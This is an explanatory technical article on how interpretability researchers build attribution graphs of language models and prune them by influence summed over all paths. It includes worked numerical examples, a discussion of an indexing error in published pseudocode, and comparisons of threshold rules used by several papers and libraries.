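# Pruning attribution graphs by indirect influence over all paths

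## What an attribution graph contains and why it has to be cut down

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at its output on one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, the concepts active inside the model and the candidate next words. Each edge has a number for how much one node added to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their internal parts, build these graphs to find the intermediate steps behind an answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, too many for a person to read, so researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little effect on the output. The pruning rule determines which steps a reader sees.

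*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the method in its present form. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. One of the prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, units that respond to Dallas increase the activity of units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to promote the word "Austin". The Dallas units also promote "Austin" without going through the Texas units.

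### From layers to features

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns each one a vector, its embedding. Each layer computes something from the vector at each position and adds the result to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from other token positions, and a set of weights called the attention pattern determines how much comes from each position. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time and contain the model's neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

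Each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any point equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Anything a later component computes linearly from the stream is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each earlier component. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) bases its analysis on this fact.

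MLP layers make attribution difficult. A single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so contributions from earlier layers do not simply add up in its output. A transcoder addresses both problems. It is an auxiliary network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The dot product of the encoder vector with the MLP's input, plus a constant bias, is the feature's preactivation. An activation function sets this to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The result is the feature's activation, and the transcoder adds the decoder vector, scaled by the activation, to its output.

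Many features match a concept that a person can name, usually after looking at the texts that activate the feature most. Dunefsky and colleagues could also interpret features from the weights alone. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct effect included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that it represents Polish surnames.

The original transcoder covers one layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens the chains in the graph, because one feature can replace a series of near-duplicates in successive layers. Their largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features. Per-layer transcoders remain in use because they take less compute to train. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026)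 uses a set for the open Qwen-3 models with 163,840 features in each layer.

### The local replacement model

Replacing a model's MLPs outright with transcoders gives only a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model with a 10-million-feature transcoder, using prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. The copy matched the original's top next-token prediction about half the time. Small reconstruction errors in early layers compound in later ones.

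To study a particular prompt, they build a local replacement model instead. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. Transcoder features replace the MLPs, and an error term at each layer adds back what the transcoder missed. They fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its scale) at their recorded values. Every activation and logit on that prompt then matches the original exactly. The match does not carry over to other prompts, because the error terms were computed for this one. It also does not prove that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

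Fixing these quantities makes the arithmetic linear. An attention layer's output is a weighted sum of linear transformations of the vectors at other positions. The weights depend nonlinearly on those vectors, but once the weights are held constant, doubling a vector doubles its contribution. Dividing by a constant denominator is also linear. The transcoder has already replaced the MLP's nonlinearity with features that each add a fixed vector in proportion to their activation. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation function, which applies after the inputs are summed, so a feature's preactivation is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did. By default, it also omits inactive features.

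### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node:

- Token nodes hold the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.
- Feature nodes stand for active features, one node for each feature at each token position, so a feature active on two tokens appears twice.
- Error nodes hold the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce.
- Logit nodes stand for candidate next tokens. The open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released takes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

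Edges start at token, feature or error nodes and end at feature or logit nodes. No edge leads into an error node, because the local replacement model treats the error as a constant, so an explanation traced back to an error node can go no further.

For a source feature s and a target t, the weight of the edge is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's preactivation would rise for each extra unit of that activation. The linear weight w covers every route from the source's decoder vector to the target's encoder vector that avoids other features, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads with their patterns fixed. Token and error nodes have no activation, so their own vectors take the place of the scaled decoder vector. For a logit node, Hanna and Ameisen measure the effect on that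 logit relative to the average over the vocabulary.

The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, excluding the feature's constant bias. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write this as h(t) = Σ A(s→t), summing over all sources s. The table below shows an example for a "Texas" feature, using invented numbers.

| Source | Activation | Linear weight | Edge into "Texas" |
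|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" feature | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "foreign country" feature | 3.0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Token "Dallas" | – | – | 0.3 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.2 |
| **Sum (preactivation)** | | | **2.4** |

If the feature's threshold is 1.0, it is active with a value of 2.4, and a(s) is 2.4 in all of its outgoing edges. The negative edge from "foreign country" lowers the feature's activation but doesn't switch it off.

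### Effects that pass through other features

An edge records only the direct effect of a source on its target, which is what the source adds without passing through another feature. A feature's influence can be mostly indirect. Suppose the linear weight from "Texas" to the "Austin" logit is 0.5, and the "Dallas" feature supplies 2.0 of the 2.4 units of "Texas". "Dallas" then contributes 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the logit through "Texas". If its own edge to the logit is only 0.05, a reader who ranks features by their direct edges to the output will discard "Dallas", even though its indirect contribution is twenty times its direct one.

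Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern in a prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Features for the word "Analytics" contribute to the output "DAG" mostly through intermediate groups of features, which promote an A in the right place, then "DA", then the whole string.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a similar case by intervening on models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", and features for "accountant" are already active at that point. Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to produce "an". To test whether the features act on the output directly, they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects could reach it. Zeroing the features then did much less damage. Multiplying their activations, which had helped failing models before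 the freezing, now hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the effect apparently passes through features that promote "a" or "an". The tasks cover only simple grammatical agreement, but they show that direct edges can misrank features in a running model.

### How large the graphs are

Sparse features are still numerous. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per prompt token, with an average of 88 for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 235 for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The number of feature nodes grows in proportion to prompt length, and the number of possible edges grows roughly with its square. At 235 features per token, a twenty-token prompt has 4,700 feature nodes and about 11 million pairs of them. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a later token back to an earlier one. This rules out around half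 of the pairs but still leaves several million, which is consistent with their report that graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts.

The problem extends beyond language models to diffusion models, which are networks that generate data by removing noise in steps. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, and a typical graph has about a thousand nodes and 100,000 edges, even after merging the copies of each feature at different positions. Only a small fraction of these edges matter much to the target.

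Pruning is worthwhile because, as Ameisen and colleagues found, a small subgraph usually accounts for most of the significant paths from input to output. Their default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, though the exact figures depend on prompt length. Most of the reduction in edges follows from removing nodes. Keeping one node in ten keeps about one pair of nodes in a hundred, so if edges were spread evenly, removing nodes would cut the edge count by a factor of about 100, and deleting weak edges between the surviving nodes would account for the remaining factor of five.

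Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then merge features with similar roles into supernodes by hand, which produces the tidy diagrams in published case studies.

### Two simpler ways to cut

Before Anthropic's method, Dunefsky and colleagues pruned by following the strongest contributions backwards. Their search starts at a target feature and computes how much each earlier component contributes to it. It keeps the N components that contribute most, treats each as a new target, and repeats. After every round, it keeps only the N best paths of the current length. After a set number of rounds, a second procedure merges the surviving paths into one graph and adds up the contributions of paths that share a node or an edge. Attention heads are separate nodes in their graphs, whereas Anthropic's method folds attention into the edges.

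This search does find indirect contributors, as long as each step on the way to them ranks near the top. It loses other things:

- It ranks contributions with their signs, so a feature that strongly suppresses the target comes last and drops out, however much the output depends on it.
- It discards paths before adding them up. With N set to 5, five paths worth 2 units each would survive while forty paths worth 0.5 each would disappear, although the forty together supply 20 units and the five only 10. If all forty ran through one feature, that feature would vanish from the explanation despite carrying the larger share.
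- It stops after a fixed number of steps and cannot see beyond them.

A second approach deletes every edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed value ε. Yang and colleagues describe this rule in the method section of their study of Gemma 3, a model that takes both images and text, but they pruned the graphs in their experiments with cumulative influence thresholds instead. The rule takes little compute and treats strong negative edges the same as strong positive ones.

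Its weakness is that the same threshold means different things at different targets. With ε set to 1, a feature with a preactivation of 1.0 loses an edge that contributes 0.9 of it, while a feature with a preactivation of 80 keeps an edge that contributes only 2. Scales also differ between layers. The pruning procedure in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which works on graphs of whole hidden states, offers both a single global threshold and a mode that keeps a fixed share of the total relevance at each transition between layers. Either way, the graph may end up disconnected, because when one link in a chain falls below the cut, everything upstream of it loses that route to the output.

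Weak edges can also matter in combination. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) deals with circuits of attention heads in a task where the model must name the person who receives an object. The cut-off has to be lenient enough to keep "S-inhibition heads", which have low attribution scores but work with other heads to steer the model away from repeating the giver's name.

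A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for a feature's downstream effects. It keeps a large edge into a feature that affects nothing, and may remove a modest edge into a feature on which the whole answer depends. Ameisen and colleagues instead rank each node by its influence on the output over all paths, computed with a single matrix calculation.

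## Adding up influence over every path to the output

To score a node, Ameisen and colleagues add up the strengths of all the paths from that node to the output. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights, after rescaling each weight to a share of the total input to its target. A graph with millions of edges has far too many paths to list, but matrix algebra can add up their strengths without listing them.

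This example uses a seven-node graph with invented numbers, small enough to check by hand. T1 and T2 are tokens in the prompt; P, Q and R are features; E is an error node; and L is the logit of the predicted token.

| Target | Incoming edges | Sum with signs | Sum without signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | T1 +3, E +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | T2 +2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | P +3, Q −1 | 2 | 4 |
| L | R +5, P +3, Q −1, E +1 | 8 | 10 |

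P acts on L both directly and through R. Q has negative edges to R and L, so its influence on the output is negative along both routes.

### Turning edge weights into shares

The method first takes the absolute value of each edge, so −1 counts as much as +1. It then divides each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. P's inputs of 3 and 1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The result is a matrix A whose entry A[t, s] is the share of target t's input that comes from source s.

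| Target | T1 | T2 | E | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each of these rows sums to 1. The full matrix also has rows for T1, T2 and E, which contain only zeros because no edge leads into a token or an error node. (The published pseudocode replaces any row sum below 0.00000001 with that number, so these rows don't cause a division by zero.) The column for L contains only zeros too, because no edge leaves a logit.

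Without the division, the products along paths would be misleading. Suppose that the features have no bias, so R has an activation of 3 − 1 = 2, and at that activation it adds 5 to L. Multiplying the original edges along the path from P through R to L gives 3 × 5 = 15, although L receives only 8 in total. R adds 2.5 to L per unit of activation, so the 3 units from P contribute 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 through R. The product is twice that because the 5 already includes R's activation of 2. With shares, P supplies three quarters of the input to R and R supplies half of the input to L, so the path gets a strength of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

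The division also makes the inputs to every feature sum to 1, whatever its preactivation. This removes the differences in scale that make a fixed cut-off on edge weights unreliable.

### Counting paths with powers of the matrix

The matrix A contains the strengths of all one-step paths. A two-step path from s to t passes through some node m in between, and its strength is A[t, m] × A[m, s]. Adding this up over every possible m gives

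(A²)[t, s] = Σₘ A[t, m] × A[m, s]

which is the definition of multiplying A by itself. Nodes that do not lie between s and t contribute nothing, because at least one of the two factors is zero. For the paths from P to L, the only possible middle node is R, so the entry in A² is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. For T1 the middle node is P, and the entry is 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225.

Multiplying by A again adds another step. The entry of A³ for T1 and L is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.281, the strength of the path that runs through P and then R. In general, Aᵏ holds the total strength of all paths with exactly k edges. For the row that belongs to L, the three powers give these values:

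| Source | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.675 |
| T1 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.281 | 0.506 |
| R | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| E | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.094 | 0.269 |
| Q | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.225 |
| T2 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| **Sum** | **1.0** | **0.9** | **0.5** | **2.4** |

R has the largest direct edge to the output L, but P ranks above it because P has a sizeable direct edge of its own and also supplies most of R's input. T1 ranks second even though it has no direct edge to L.

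### Why the sum comes to an end

Adding up all the powers gives the influence of every node on every other node:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

This is a Neumann series, the matrix counterpart of the geometric series x + x² + x³ + …. A geometric series has a finite sum only if x is strictly between −1 and 1, and a Neumann series generally needs a similar limit on the size of the matrix. For an attribution graph, the sum is always finite because every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so no path can return to a node it has left, and there is a longest path. In the small graph, the longest paths have three edges, so A⁴ and all higher powers are zero.

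The limit is low in real graphs too, because a path can pass through at most one feature in each layer. The 18-layer research model that Ameisen and colleagues studied has no MLP in its first layer, so a path goes through at most 17 features and has at most 18 edges. The series therefore stops after A¹⁸, even when the graph has thousands of nodes.

A short calculation then replaces the series with a single inverse. Let d be the number of edges in the longest path, and let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying out the brackets makes all the middle terms cancel:

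(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aᵈ) = I − Aᵈ⁺¹ = I

The last step holds because Aᵈ⁺¹ is zero. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of I − A. It contains one term too many, namely I, which stands for paths of length zero from each node to itself. Subtracting it leaves

B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The result is exact, and the inverse always exists.

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to find which features to change when correcting a fact in a language model. It states the formula under the condition ‖A‖ < 1, where ‖A‖ is a measure of the matrix's size. This condition is sufficient, but the formula holds without it when the graph has no cycles, and a normalised matrix can fail to meet it. For example, if ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, it is exactly 1 for the small graph. The appendix to *SCAN* gives a better argument, based on A being nilpotent, meaning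 that some power of it is zero.

### Several candidate tokens

The small graph has one logit, but real graphs usually have several. Ameisen and colleagues average the rows of B that belong to logit nodes, weighting each row by its token's probability. A feature that matters only for an unlikely token therefore scores low.

Suppose the small graph has a second candidate token, M, with a probability of 0.2, leaving 0.8 for L. M receives three quarters of its input from Q and one quarter from P. Q's influence on M is 0.75, so its overall influence rises from 0.225 to 0.8 × 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.33. P's overall influence falls from 0.675 to 0.59, and R's falls from 0.5 to 0.4 because R has no path to M. With logits added, the graph explains the model's distribution over the leading candidates rather than the choice of one token.

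The pseudocode uses the probabilities without rescaling them to sum to 1. If the logit nodes together cover 95% of the probability, every influence is 5% lower than a true average would be, but the order of the nodes stays the same.

### Influence as the chance of a visit

Because the shares into each target sum to 1, they can serve as probabilities, and influence then has a concrete meaning. Start at L and step backwards along an edge, picking each source with a probability equal to its share of the input. From L, the next node is R with probability 0.5, P with probability 0.3, and Q or E with probability 0.1 each. Continue in the same way until the walk arrives at a token or an error node, where there are no more inputs to follow. (With several logits, pick the starting point according to the token probabilities.) The small graph allows seven different walks:

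| Walk backwards from L | Probability | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.100 | 1 |
| P, T1 | 0.225 | 2 |
| P, E | 0.075 | 2 |
| Q, T2 | 0.100 | 2 |
| R, P, T1 | 0.281 | 3 |
| R, P, E | 0.094 | 3 |
| R, Q, T2 | 0.125 | 3 |

The probability of being at a given node after k steps is that node's entry in the L row of Aᵏ. No walk visits a node twice, so adding these entries over all k gives the probability of ever visiting the node, which is also the node's influence. Four of the seven walks pass through P, and their probabilities add up to 0.675.

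No node can therefore have an influence above 1, however many paths run through it. Every walk ends at exactly one token or error node, so the influences of the tokens and errors sum to 1. Here T1 and T2 account for 0.731 and E for the other 0.269, so about 27% of the walks end in something the transcoder failed to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues base one of their quality measures on this split.

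The nodes' influences sum to more than 1 because most walks visit several nodes. Each step of a walk lands on one node, so the total equals the average number of steps. In the small graph, that is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.4, the same total as in the earlier table.

The influences of different nodes overlap, so they can't be read as separate shares of the output. Every walk that reaches T1 goes through P first, so adding T1's 0.506 to P's 0.675 counts those walks twice. Q and T2 have equal influence because T2 is the only input to Q, and every walk that visits one visits the other. In a long chain where each feature's only input is the previous feature, all the features have the same influence. An influence of 0.675 also doesn't mean that removing P would lower the logit by 67.5%, because the calculation discards the signs.

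### Path length

Ameisen and colleagues measure how hard a graph is to read by the length of its paths, since a longer chain has more links to interpret. They count only paths from token embeddings to logits. For each length ℓ, they add up the influence that reaches the output from tokens in at most ℓ steps, then divide by the tokens' total influence.

The average of 2.4 steps in the small graph is not quite the same quantity, because it also includes walks that end at the error node E. Among the four walks that end at tokens, two-step walks have 44% of the probability and three-step walks have 56%, so the average is 2.56 steps. Excluding the walks that end at E raises the average here because one of them has only one step.

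Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for one built with per-layer transcoders, with 10 million features in both cases. A path with two edges goes from a token through one feature to the logit, so these averages correspond to 1.3 and 2.7 features per path. Both figures come from a single prompt, an analogy between capital cities. For a wider set of prompts, they plot the average share of influence at each path length, using unpruned graphs. They consider shorter paths one of the main advantages of cross-layer transcoders.

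Much of the difference comes from features that repeat each other. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and lowers the risk that one missing link will cut off everything further back.

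However, the shorter path may misrepresent the model. In the same example, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so if the original model does work this way, the longer graph is more faithful.

Path length also affects the influence scores. Seven near-duplicates in a chain, each with an influence of 0.3, add 2.1 to the total, while a single feature that replaces all seven adds 0.3. The pruning rule sets its cut-offs as a fixed share of total influence, so the same share can correspond to rather different amounts of explanation in the two kinds of graph.

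### What the calculation costs

The matrix B contains the influence of every node on every other node, but ranking nodes by their effect on the output requires only the rows for the logits. Let w be a row of weights with the token probabilities at the logit nodes and zeros everywhere else. The influences on the output are then

x = wB = wA + wA² + wA³ + …

and there is no need to compute B or any power of A. Multiply w by A to get the one-step influences. Multiply the result by A again to get the two-step influences, and continue until nothing is left. The sum of these rows is x. In the small graph, this produces the columns of the influence table one after another.

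For a graph with n nodes, inverting I − A takes on the order of n³ operations, while multiplying a row by A takes about n². With 5,000 nodes, inversion takes roughly 125 billion operations, more than 250 times as many as the roughly 450 million needed for 18 row multiplications, the maximum for the research model. Storing B requires 25 million numbers, and storing x requires 5,000.

A single backward pass through the graph gives the same result. The series for x rearranges to x = (w + x)A, so a node's influence is the sum, over all its targets, of each target's influence times the node's share of that target's input. For logits, the sum uses their probabilities in place of influence. For P this gives 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.675. If the calculation starts at the output and works towards the tokens, it has the influence of every target before it reaches a node, and it uses each edge only once.

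A full inverse is still practical to compute for a graph of this size. Building the graph takes more computation, because the method runs one backward pass through the model for each node whose inputs it computes. Ameisen and colleagues found that these passes account for most of the computation. Avoiding the full inverse matters more when a program recalculates the influences many times, as it does if it prunes while still building the graph.

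Faster multiplication does not reduce the memory needed to store the adjacency matrix, which Hanna and colleagues warn can become prohibitively large for long prompts. The command-line version of their library considers at most 7,500 feature nodes by default, which still allows more than 56 million pairs of features.

Some uses need more than the logit rows of B. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another with the results of ablation, which required scores for many pairs of features. *SCAN* ranks the sources of every target separately, so it needs all of B as well. Liu and colleagues calculate B by repeating the step Aₖ = A × Aₖ₋₁ + A, starting from A₁ = A. Aₖ includes all paths of up to k edges, so it equals B once k reaches the length of the longest path. They rely on the many zeros in A to keep the multiplications fast.

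### A slip in the published pseudocode

The pseudocode in the appendix of *Circuit Tracing* contains an error. It defines A with targets as rows and sources as columns and computes B correctly, but it then calculates the influences as `matrix_multiply(B, logit_weights)`, which puts the weights on the wrong side of B.

With B on the left, node t's entry is the sum of B[t, s] × w[s] over all sources s. The weights are zero except at logits, so the entry measures how much the logits influence t. Logits have no outgoing edges, so every node gets a score of zero. The next line divides by the sum of the scores, which is also zero. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic the result is "not a number", and because any comparison with that value is false, the program would keep no nodes.

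The same line appears in the function that prunes edges, where the failure is harder to notice. That function then sets each logit's score to its probability, so edges that lead straight into a logit still get sensible scores. All other edges get zero, so the function as written would remove every indirect path.

The correct product is wB, or equivalently the transpose of B times w. This matches the paper's main text, which describes a weighted average of the rows of B that belong to logits. Hanna and colleagues write that circuit-tracer prunes with this algorithm, and its pruned graphs contain features. If its code uses the pseudocode's indexing, it can't be multiplying in the printed order, because those graphs would then be empty.

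Such mix-ups are easy to make because half the literature on graphs puts sources in rows. *SCAN* has a similar error in its appendix. It orders the nodes from lower to higher layers and states that A[i, j] is zero whenever i ≥ j, which would be true if rows were sources, but the paper defines rows as targets. One can catch such errors by checking that the influences of all tokens and error nodes add up to the sum of the logit weights.

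### Variants that keep signs or skip the division

The published pseudocode uses absolute values, but Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero before normalising. In the small graph this removes both edges that leave Q, so Q and T2 have no influence and P rises from 0.675 to 0.889. The shares still sum to 1 for each target, so influence can still be read in terms of random walks, but the walks can no longer follow edges through which a node suppresses its target.

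*SCAN* departs further from the original. Its one-step score is the gradient of the target with respect to the source, multiplied by the source's activation. This score closely resembles the edge weight of an attribution graph. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, they sum the powers of the matrix of these scores, keeping the signs and not dividing by the inputs to each target. They normalise only afterwards, when ranking each target's sources and deciding which edges to cut.

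Applying that recipe to the small graph gives a very different order:

| Source | Normalised influence | Signed sum without normalising |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.675 | 18 |
| T1 | 0.506 | 54 |
| R | 0.500 | 5 |
| E | 0.269 | 19 |
| Q | 0.225 | −6 |
| T2 | 0.225 | −12 |

T1 moves to the top, and E, with one small edge to L and another to P, overtakes both P and R. This happens because of the double counting described earlier. Each additional step multiplies the score by another edge weight, so long paths dominate when most weights are above 1. If every edge were a tenth as large, R would have the highest signed sum, 0.5, and T1, with 0.135, would rank behind both P and E, but the normalised influences would not change.

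Liu and colleagues justify the products by analogy with the chain rule, but the analogy isn't exact. The chain rule multiplies only the derivatives along a path, whereas their scores also include an activation at every step, so the product for a path through R has R's activation as an extra factor. Normalising the sums afterwards does not correct this, because the paths through strongly active features already have too much weight.

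It is unclear how much this matters in practice. After 1,000 successive edits to Gemma 2 2B, *SCAN* made every requested change on the CounterFact benchmark, and 92% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. These experiments compare *SCAN* with other editing methods, not with other ways of scoring nodes. *SCAN* also edits only those features in the pruned graph that are active on the last token of the subject's name, so a poor ranking elsewhere in the graph might do little harm.

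The code may also differ from the description. The paper's algorithm uses a single threshold, but the list of settings gives separate thresholds for nodes and edges. For two of the three main models, these are 0.8 and 0.98, the same as the defaults in circuit-tracer.

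## Removing nodes and then edges by cumulative influence

Ameisen and colleagues use the influence scores to prune a graph in two passes. The first pass removes nodes, and the second removes edges between the nodes that remain. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Build the matrix A of normalised absolute edge weights.
2. Compute each node's influence on the logits.
3. Sort the nodes from most to least influential. Each node's cumulative share is its own influence plus that of all nodes above it, divided by the total for all nodes.
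4. Keep the nodes at the top of the list, up to the node threshold (0.8 by default). Delete the others and all their edges.
5. Build A again from the surviving edges, so that the shares into each target sum to 1 once more, and recompute the influences.
6. Set each logit's influence to its probability. Then score every edge from a source s to a target t as A[t, s] times the influence of t.
7. Sort the edges by score and keep those at the top, up to the edge threshold (0.98 by default). Delete the others.

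Without the correction for logits in step 6, every edge into a logit would score zero, and the second pass would delete the last step of every path.

### Cutting the nodes

In the small graph with invented numbers, the influences add up to 2.4, which gives these cumulative shares:

| Node | Influence | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.675 | 0.281 |
| T1 | 0.506 | 0.492 |
| R | 0.500 | 0.701 |
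| E | 0.269 | 0.813 |
| Q | 0.225 | 0.906 |
| T2 | 0.225 | 1.000 |

A threshold of 0.8 falls between the cumulative shares of R and E, and the published versions of the rule differ on whether to keep E. The pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues keeps a node only if its cumulative share is at most the threshold. That leaves P, T1 and R, which hold 70.1% of the influence. Hanna and Ameisen keep the smallest number of top-ranked nodes whose combined influence reaches the threshold, so they would also keep E and retain 81.3%.

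The command-line documentation for the library by Hanna and colleagues describes the rule as "keep nodes with cumulative influence >= threshold". This would keep E, Q and T2 and delete the three most influential nodes if it were applied to each node separately. The description makes sense only if "cumulative influence" means the total influence of all retained nodes, in which case it matches the rule that Hanna and Ameisen use.

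Apart from ties, the two rules differ by at most one node. This hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes, but it can matter a lot in a very small one. If the top node alone holds more than 80% of the influence, the pseudocode keeps nothing, while the other rule keeps that node.

The pseudocode switches to the second rule for edges. It finds the first edge at which the cumulative share reaches the threshold, then keeps every edge with an equal or higher score.

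### Logits, tokens and error nodes

The pseudocode puts all nodes in one list and exempts none, so taken literally it would delete the output that the graph should explain. L has an influence of zero, so it ranks last, with a cumulative share of 1.0, well above the threshold. Any working program has to keep the logits regardless of their rank. The library by Hanna and colleagues evidently does so, because its interface lets users select logits and input embeddings in a pruned graph.

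Tokens have an influence, so a program can rank them like any other node. In the small graph, T2 falls below the cut under both rules. If a program exempts tokens from pruning, T2 stays in the diagram but has no edges, because its only edge led to Q. A reader might conclude that this word had no effect, although 22.5% of the backward walks from L end at T2.

The choice matters more for error nodes. Deleting E gives a simpler diagram but hides the fact that part of the computation is unexplained. Keeping every error node takes up a lot of space. A twenty-token prompt in the 18-layer research model has 17 × 20 = 340 of them, one for each MLP layer at each position, and the pruned graph may have only a few hundred nodes in total. *DifFRACT* nevertheless keeps all error nodes in its graphs of diffusion models. The command-line documentation for the library by Hanna and colleagues gives a single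 node threshold and lists no exemptions. If error nodes are ranked together with features, only the influential ones survive.

A third option is to leave tokens and errors out of the ranking. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which describes a pipeline for grouping and labelling features, computes the cumulative share over features only. In the small graph, the features have a total influence of 1.4, and the cumulative shares become 0.482 for P, 0.839 for R and 1.0 for Q. The smallest set that reaches a threshold of 0.8 is P and R. Because the total excludes tokens and errors, thresholds for this ranking aren't directly comparable with thresholds for rankings that include them.

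### Renormalising after the first cut

Suppose that a program follows the pseudocode's node rule but exempts L. The first pass then leaves T1, P, R and L, with four edges between them. Step 5 recalculates the shares from these edges alone:

| Target | Source | Share before the cut | Share after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | T1 | 0.75 | 1.000 |
| R | P | 0.75 | 1.000 |
| L | R | 0.50 | 0.625 |
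| L | P | 0.30 | 0.375 |

T1 now appears to supply all of P's input, although a quarter of it came from the error node E. P appears to supply all of R's input, because Q has been removed. L has lost two small inputs, and the shares of its remaining inputs have grown by a quarter.

The influences also change. R rises from 0.5 to 0.625. P and T1 both rise to 1.0, because every walk backwards from L now passes through P and ends at T1. In the full graph, only 50.6% of the walks end at T1. The new values describe the surviving subgraph, so anyone who takes them to describe the model will overestimate how much the prompt's first token explains.

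The surviving edges may no longer add up to the target's value either. R has a preactivation of 2, but its only surviving input is +3 from P, because pruning removed the −1 from Q. L's surviving inputs still add up to 8, but only because the deleted edges, +1 from E and −1 from Q, cancel.

*DifFRACT* also rebuilds the matrix after cutting nodes, so the edge scores depend only on the nodes that remain. If a program scored the edges with their original shares instead, and a feature had lost most of its inputs in the first pass, the edges from its few remaining inputs would get low scores, and the second pass might remove them too.

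### Scoring and cutting the edges

An edge's score is the probability that a walk backwards from the output crosses that edge. For example, the walk crosses the edge from P to R if it visits R and then steps to P. It visits R with probability 0.625 and always steps from there to P, so the edge scores 0.625. The scores of a node's outgoing edges add up to its influence. P's edges to R and L score 0.625 and 0.375, so P's influence is 1.0.

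The table compares these scores with two alternatives: scoring without renormalisation, and renormalising with E still in the graph.

| Edge | Not renormalised, E removed | Renormalised, E removed | Renormalised, E kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1→P | 0.506 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| R→L | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.556 |
| P→R | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.556 |
| P→L | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| E→P | – | – | 0.222 |
| E→L | – | – | 0.111 |
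| **Sum** | **1.681** | **2.625** | **2.444** |

After E is removed and the shares are renormalised, the top three edges account for 2.25 of the total 2.625, or 85.7%. This is below the default edge threshold of 0.98, so the fourth edge stays too and the second pass removes nothing. At a threshold of 0.85, the top three are enough, and the second pass removes the edge from P to L. The graph is then a chain from T1 through P and R to L, and a reader would not know that P also directly adds 3 of the logit's total of 8.

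Renormalising the shares causes the edge from P to L to be removed. With the original shares, the top three edges hold only 82.2% of the total, so this edge would be kept at a threshold of 0.85.

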